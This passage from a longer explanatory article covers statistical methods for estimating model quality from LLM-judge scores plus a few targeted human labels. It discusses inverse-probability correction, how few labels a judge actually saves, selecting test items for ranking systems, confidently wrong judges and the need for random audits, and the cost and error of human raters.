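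A label that is probably wrong isn't always worth correcting, because a mistake on two almost equally good responses hardly hurts the policy. A program could instead predict how much a human label on each pair would improve the policy, but to learn this it would need results from many training runs with different mixtures of human and model labels.

### Estimating a score from a few human labels

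A developer who wants to know how good a finished model is needs an accurate average, and the labels don't have to teach the model anything. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine a model's predictions for every item with human labels for some of them. For each item, let f be the judge's score, Y the label a person would give, and π the item's chance of going to a person. Let ξ be 1 if it does go to a person and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

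average over all items of [f + (Y − f) × ξ/π].

The second term corrects the judge's scores. An item with a 5% chance of selection gets a correction multiplied by 20, because it stands for about 20 items like it. On average, ξ/π equals 1, so the judge's score cancels out and leaves the human label. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is terrible, though it is less precise.

In this invented example, a judge passes or fails 1,000 responses, and the developer sends more of the doubtful ones to people.

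| | Judge is confident | Judge is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 900 | 100 |
| Passed by the judge | 720 | 100 |
| People would pass | 720 | 40 |
| Chance of a human label | 5% | 50% |
| Typical number of human labels | 45 | 50 |
| Passes among those labels | 36 | 20 |

The true pass rate is 76%, but the judge's is 82%. The plain average of the human labels is much too low, at 56 passes out of 95, or 59%, because more than half of the labels come from a group that makes up a tenth of the responses. Anyone who picks items for their difficulty and then averages the labels will make this mistake, which the formula avoids. Of the 50 doubtful responses that people read, 30 fail although the judge passed them. Each counts as −1/0.5, or −2, so the corrections total −60 and reduce the judge's 820 passes to 760, or 76%.

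A real sample would differ a little by chance. With 95 human labels chosen at random and no judge, the typical error would be 4.2 percentage points. Adding the judge's scores reduces it to 2.4, and concentrating the labels on doubtful responses reduces it to 0.8. The estimate is most accurate when each response's chance of being selected for a human label is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on responses of that kind.

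Dividing by the chance of selection works only if every response had a known chance above zero. If a researcher picks 95 interesting responses by hand, nobody knows how likely each was to be picked, and no weight can make up for the responses the researcher would never have picked.

Zrnic and Candès tried the method on an opinion survey, census data and protein structures. On the survey, it needed about 25% fewer labels than the same correction with randomly chosen labels, and 70% to 85% fewer than random sampling without a model. But when the predictor was trained on only ten examples, choosing by uncertainty could be worse than choosing at random until the researchers began retraining the predictor on the new labels.

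Savings on comparisons of text are likely to be smaller. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews a study still needs when a judge model has scored everything. Suppose a study without a judge would need n* reviews. With randomly chosen items and an unlimited number of judge scores, it still needs

n* × (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores predict. If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, the minimum is 60, and 2,000 judge scores bring the number down to 65.

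For comparisons, if each response wins half the time and the judge errs equally often in both directions, R² is (2a − 1)², where a is the rate at which the judge agrees with people.

| Judge agrees with a human label | Human labels still needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 65% | 91% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 85% | 51% |
| 95% | 19% |

Judge models have often agreed with people on about two thirds of ordinary comparisons. A judge that accurate would save only about a tenth of the human labels, however many pairs it scored. Assigning more of the human labels to the kinds of item the judge predicts badly helps a little more. In Kim's examples, this saves up to 12.9% when R² is 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

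### Choosing test items to rank systems

Often a developer only needs to know which of several systems is best. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025), Zouhar, Cui and Sachan looked for the test items that would let them rank the systems with the fewest human ratings. They used stored ratings of machine translations and of summaries by 17 systems, and used an automatic score to help choose items. The table gives the number of items each selection rule needed to rank the systems as accurately as random sampling did.

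| Items chosen | Translations | Translations, before any system has run | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average scores | 85% | 107% | 74% |
| Widest variation in scores between systems | 81% | 97% | 83% |
| Scores that rank the systems as the whole test does | 71% | 90% | 71% |
| Most varied outputs | 77% | 79% | 89% |

The first rule, which picks the hardest items, was the least useful for translations. An item that every system fails doesn't show which system is better. The rule is also unfair to any system whose outputs helped choose the items, because the test then concentrates on that system's weaknesses.

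Zouhar and colleagues don't reweight the chosen items. That is reasonable for a ranking, since all the systems are rated on the same items, but the average rating on them wouldn't be a fair estimate of any system's quality. Items on which the systems differ most also tend to exaggerate the gaps between them.

The results depended on the automatic score. Rules that relied on simple word-matching scores did no better than random sampling, and sometimes did worse. Even a good score misses some kinds of fault. Items with those faults don't look unusual, so people may never see them.

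### Errors that the judge makes with confidence

Sending people only the doubtful examples assumes that the judge's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Li and colleagues found that 12% to 21% of JEV's errors on preferences, depending on the benchmark, came with a confidence of at least 0.9. For GPT-6, the share was 25% to 41%. If people saw only the examples with confidence below 0.9, they would miss all of these errors. Confidence was a less reliable sign of correctness when the wrong answer was better presented. On long free text without a reference answer, every language model they tested as a judge performed close to chance but was still confident.

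A second judge model catches few of these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared JEV and a similar judge with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. When JEV was confidently wrong, the other models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models repeated the errors too. Some of these errors may instead be faults in the human labels, or different habits in using the rating scale, but either way a second model isn't an independent check. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), on labelling data for online shops, criticizes similar systems for treating a stronger model as a reliable fallback.

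The procedure in *RLTHF* could even add errors of this kind. Suppose GPT-4o usually favors the longer response. The reward model learns this as the dominant pattern, so pairs with that mistake rise to the top of the ranking, where people check very few labels. A pair in which GPT-4o correctly chose the shorter response may sink to the bottom, where the program reverses the label. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. On 161,000 pairs that is at most 161 checks, and even if they found no errors, the error rate could still be almost 2%.

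The remedy is to audit some of the confident verdicts at random. In the example with 1,000 responses, suppose ten of the 720 that the judge confidently passed are bad, so the true pass rate is 75%. If people read only the doubtful group, the estimate stays at 76% no matter how many labels the developer buys. If each confident verdict has a 5% chance of being audited, the estimate is right on average. But the audit misses all ten errors 60% of the time, and each error it finds lowers the estimate by two points, so the typical error in the estimate rises from 0.8 to 1.6 points.

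A smaller chance of selection would make these jumps larger, so Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with random sampling to keep any item's chance from falling close to zero. By default, they give the two equal weight when labels arrive one at a time.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) also guarantee every item a minimum chance of an audit. Their method uses past audits to learn where human labels are hardest to predict, and its error bounds hold whenever the developer stops. On data from Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within five percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. However, the freedom to stop at any time requires more labels. A developer who fixes the sample size in advance can get a 95% interval of the same width from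 about 385 random labels, without any judge.

Random audits are also useful in training because they can show how accurate the dataset is overall, unlike the targeted labels in *RLTHF*, which come from the pairs that look worst. But if only 1% of confident verdicts are wrong, it takes about 300 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### The extra work in hard examples

Sending only the hard examples to people saves less work than the number of examples suggests. In one set of translations that Zouhar and colleagues examined, raters spent less than ten seconds on some three-word items and over three minutes on some longer ones. Items that were hard for the systems tended to take longer to rate (correlation 0.33). Raters also agree less on hard comparisons, so a developer may want several opinions on each. If the hard 6% of a dataset took twice as long per label and needed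 three raters per example, labeling it would take 36% of the time needed to label everything once.

For estimating an average, the best chance of selecting an item is proportional to its typical error divided by the square root of the time it takes. If two items have the same typical error but one takes four times as long, that one should have half the chance of being selected.

If raters will always split evenly on a pair, labeling it for training is a waste. But when estimating how often one system wins, the developer should give that pair a high chance of selection, because its label is the hardest to predict. The developer can't just count it as half a win, since only human labels can show that opinion is divided.

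Human auditors also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how their errors distort the measured accuracy of a judge. Suppose the judge and the auditors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of items, so the judge's measured accuracy will be 82% instead of 90%. A developer who knows the auditors' error rate can correct for this, but the correction assumes that the mistakes are independent. If an authoritative tone misleads both the judge and the auditors, they will agree on the wrong answer, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.
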